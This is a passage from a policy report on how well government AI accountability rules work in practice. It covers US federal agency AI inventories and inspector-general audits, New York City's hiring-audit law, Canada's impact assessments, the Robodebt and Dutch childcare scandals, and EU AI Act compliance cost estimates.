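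Homeland Security did so inconsistently, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) shows. The department explained that officers use one visa database only as an advanced search tool. It gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity tool for travellers, and deleted the safeguard information it had published for that tool. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that exempts limited trials from most of the duties. However, the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact.

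Downgrading began before the current memorandum. In 2024, Homeland Security first classed 33 per cent of its AI uses as affecting rights or safety, then cut the share to 20 per cent, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. In August 2026, the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Whether that advice is right for a particular tool depends largely on how much weight a busy recruiter gives its score.

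The Department of Veterans Affairs had a good compliance record for the AI uses it classified as high-impact, with the fields filled in for all 90 that were deployed. But it had not classified two chatbots that staff use with patient information as high-impact. In *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the department's inspector general examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, and most of those were for drafting medical notes. The sample shows that clinical use was happening, but not how common it was, because staff chose which prompts to share.

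Another product listens to appointments and drafts notes. The department had classed it as high-impact and applied the full safeguards. The chatbots could write the same notes under much looser rules. Department leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot composes new text, which can include invented facts. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise bureaucratic oversight, and M-25-21 does encourage this. The department agreed to consider by April 2027 whether the stricter safeguards should apply to the chatbots.

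### What auditors found behind the inventories

Other inspectors, at the Department of Agriculture, found gaps that could not be seen in the published records. They picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested a high impact and asked for the reviews that had classified them. Officials had not carried out or documented these reviews, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The inspectors chose the eight by judgement, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole department. They also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational uses had no formal security authorisation. This is a serious cybersecurity lapse, but it is only weak evidence of whether the systems treat people fairly.

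The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general then found a pilot, missing from the inventory, that would flag pandemic loans as possibly fraudulent. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, and the inspector general disagreed. The managers would have a reasonable argument if staff investigated every flag from scratch, but the agency had no process for deciding whether a use is high-impact. It has agreed to create one.

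The tax service's inventory omitted several tools that its officials said were for building criminal cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. An earlier audit found that Homeland Security had left 66 uses out of its public inventory without a formal justification. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes that audit and a February 2026 review, in which GAO found the required information in the department's latest inventory but did not examine whether any of the tools worked.

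Most of these gaps arise because agencies compile inventories by asking their own staff what AI they use, so a team that doesn't answer is left out. State auditors criticised New York City's government for the same reliance on self-reporting, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Purchasing records would help verify the inventories, and the Department of Agriculture has promised an AI checklist for everything its technology buyers acquire.

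Since September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer has been able to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so it should not remove the duties in M-25-21 except as that memorandum allows. The department's ban on improper mass surveillance is easier to waive. A policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

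### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 is the best-studied duty on companies. Since July 2023 it has barred employers in the city from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The central measure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

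If a tool shortlists 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. A good ratio doesn't show that the tool finds suitable people, because a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

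Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits, a rate of less than 5 per cent, and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

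The other employers may have obeyed the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a person's conclusion. The employer decides whether its tool qualifies and doesn't have to publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

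Employers' discretion may also have made the published results look better. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a worse result could stop using the tool, decide that the law did not cover it, or not publish the result. The law also largely lets auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

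A state audit suggests that discretion is only part of the explanation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential cases that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance templates. Although these are only potential violations and one company could account for several, a competent regulator would have noticed more than one case.

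New York State's audit of Local Law 144 enforcement covered the law's first two years, and the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better inspections will not clarify which employers the law covers. The city could fix that by requiring employers to publish a one-line statement when they decide a tool is exempt.

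### Canada's missing denominator

Compliance is also hard to measure in Canada. Federal departments have had to publish Algorithmic Impact Assessments since 2020, but by spring 2024 the government's public portal contained only about 20. Researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had by then listed about 300 automated tools in federal use. Many of these do not affect decisions about individuals, and the directive requiring the assessments exempts many older ones. The number of assessments that should exist is therefore somewhere between 20 and 300, and nobody outside government can calculate a compliance rate without a list of the systems the directive covers.

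Even a published assessment can be thin, as the outdated peer review of the visa triage tool shows.

### Did the duties change any decisions?

Agencies have withdrawn some systems since the American rules took effect, but they rarely say why. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of deployment around the deadline, and the Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. The timing suggests that the rules contributed to these decisions, but managers may also have used the deadline to drop projects that were already failing.

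Homeland Security retired four uses of AI between January and July 2026. One was ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, the score took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Someone under close supervision was therefore more likely to get a high score, which could justify even closer supervision. An assessor who asked where each input came from could have found this loop quickly, yet ICE used the tool for about seven years. ICE has not said publicly whether it stopped because of the loop.

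Another retired tool helped the Coast Guard spot people in distress in the water. If it was retired because of the paperwork, the duty may have led to the loss of a useful system, so a withdrawal is not necessarily a success.

Public pressure can have the same effect as an official review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, a study of the department's AI, credits civil rights groups with ending some of the department's programmes. The researchers took part in that campaign, so they are not neutral judges of its influence. The clearest case of evidence changing a decision is still Amsterdam's welfare model, which the city abandoned after its own pilot went badly.

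### Why nobody knows whether harm has fallen

To show that a duty prevents harm, researchers need to count the harm with and without it. The Department of Veterans Affairs cannot yet count the harm even with a duty in place. Its inspectors searched a patient safety system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the department could not tell which notes a chatbot had drafted.

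Some errors are likely. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5 per cent of sentences contained fabrications, and 44 per cent of those fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about 7 serious fabrications in every 1,000 sentences. Clinicians may catch most of them, but the department has no figures on how many they miss.

It is hard to measure whether the duties prevent harm because it is hard to find a fair comparison. All the agencies had the same deadline, and those that complied on time run different systems from those that did not. The government could have learned much more by introducing the duties at randomly chosen offices first. A large agency handles enough cases for researchers to detect a small improvement. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest applicants, and mandatory testing would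 cut this to 3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, a researcher would need about 5,300 honest applicants with mandatory testing and 5,300 without it, which a large agency could supply within weeks.

### Would an assessment have stopped Robodebt?

Two welfare scandals from before these laws give some idea of what an assessment can achieve. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme would assign her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The government would then demand repayment unless she could prove she hadn't earned the money. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at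 about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. Its risk model, in use from 2013, counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials often demanded the whole benefit back over a small error, a practice the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

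| Failure | Could an assessment or test have found it? | Would finding it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Yes, by comparing a few hundred old cases with payslips | Only if someone was willing to stop the scheme |
| Robodebt's lack of a legal basis | Yes; government lawyers raised it in 2014 | No; officials went ahead |
| Nationality in the Dutch model | Yes, from the list of inputs or the rate of checks by nationality | Probably, since the authority could have removed it |
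| Full repayment for small errors | It could have recorded how severe the harm was | No; changing the practice took a court or the legislature |

The Australian officials had enough information. Tribunals also ruled against individual debts from 2017, but the government neither appealed nor ended the scheme. In the Netherlands, an internal lawyer, Sandra Palmen, warned the tax authority in 2017 that it had treated parents wrongly and recommended compensation, but her superiors did not act on her advice. Officials could have ignored a private assessment as they ignored these warnings. A published assessment that included the legal advice would have been harder to ignore, because claimants' lawyers could have used it in court.

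An assessment would therefore have had a better chance of removing the discrimination from the Dutch model than of stopping Robodebt. Robodebt might also not have been covered by an AI law, because it used simple arithmetic, which probably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Canada's directive, which is not limited to AI, would cover it.

### Box-ticking or useful records?

Critics argue that agencies complete the forms after they have made the decision. The Lawfare article argues that testing meant to control deployment appears to have become a formality carried out alongside it. The case of Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that ICE officers use to identify people, supports this view. FedScoop reported from the January inventory that ICE had deployed the app while its impact assessment was still unfinished. The later entry says that sufficient monitoring protocols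 exist but gives no results or error rate.

Defenders can point out that the public learned about the missing assessment from the inventory. Wired journalists used its entries to show that the app was in use without the assessment, according to Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*. FedScoop found the deleted safeguard fields by comparing two versions of the same file. Inspectors general used the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI to challenge two agencies, and both agreed to make changes. Courts can also use gaps in the record, as in the South Wales Police case on facial recognition.

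A bad record is better than none, as the defenders say, but so far these records have mostly revealed missing safeguards. They seldom show that a system makes mistakes, because most entries give a yes or no instead of a test result. Agencies could make the records much more useful by publishing error rates and keeping every earlier version online. Someone with the power to act also needs to read them. New York's audits had been public for two years when state auditors found that the city had done little with them.

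### What compliance costs

The main cost figures are forecasts by parties with a stake in the debate. The European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value.

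The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the industry-supported ITIF, estimated far higher costs: €31 billion for the European economy over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study objected that the estimate overstated how many firms and systems would bear the full cost.

Much of the gap comes from the cost of a quality management system. The supporting study estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting it up, while a medical device maker would only need to adapt its existing system. For a start-up with a single product, the expense could exceed the product's value, while a company with 20 high-risk products could spread €200,000 across them at €10,000 each. Both estimates predate the 2026 amendments, which simplified this requirement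 for smaller firms. Actual costs can't be measured until providers start complying.
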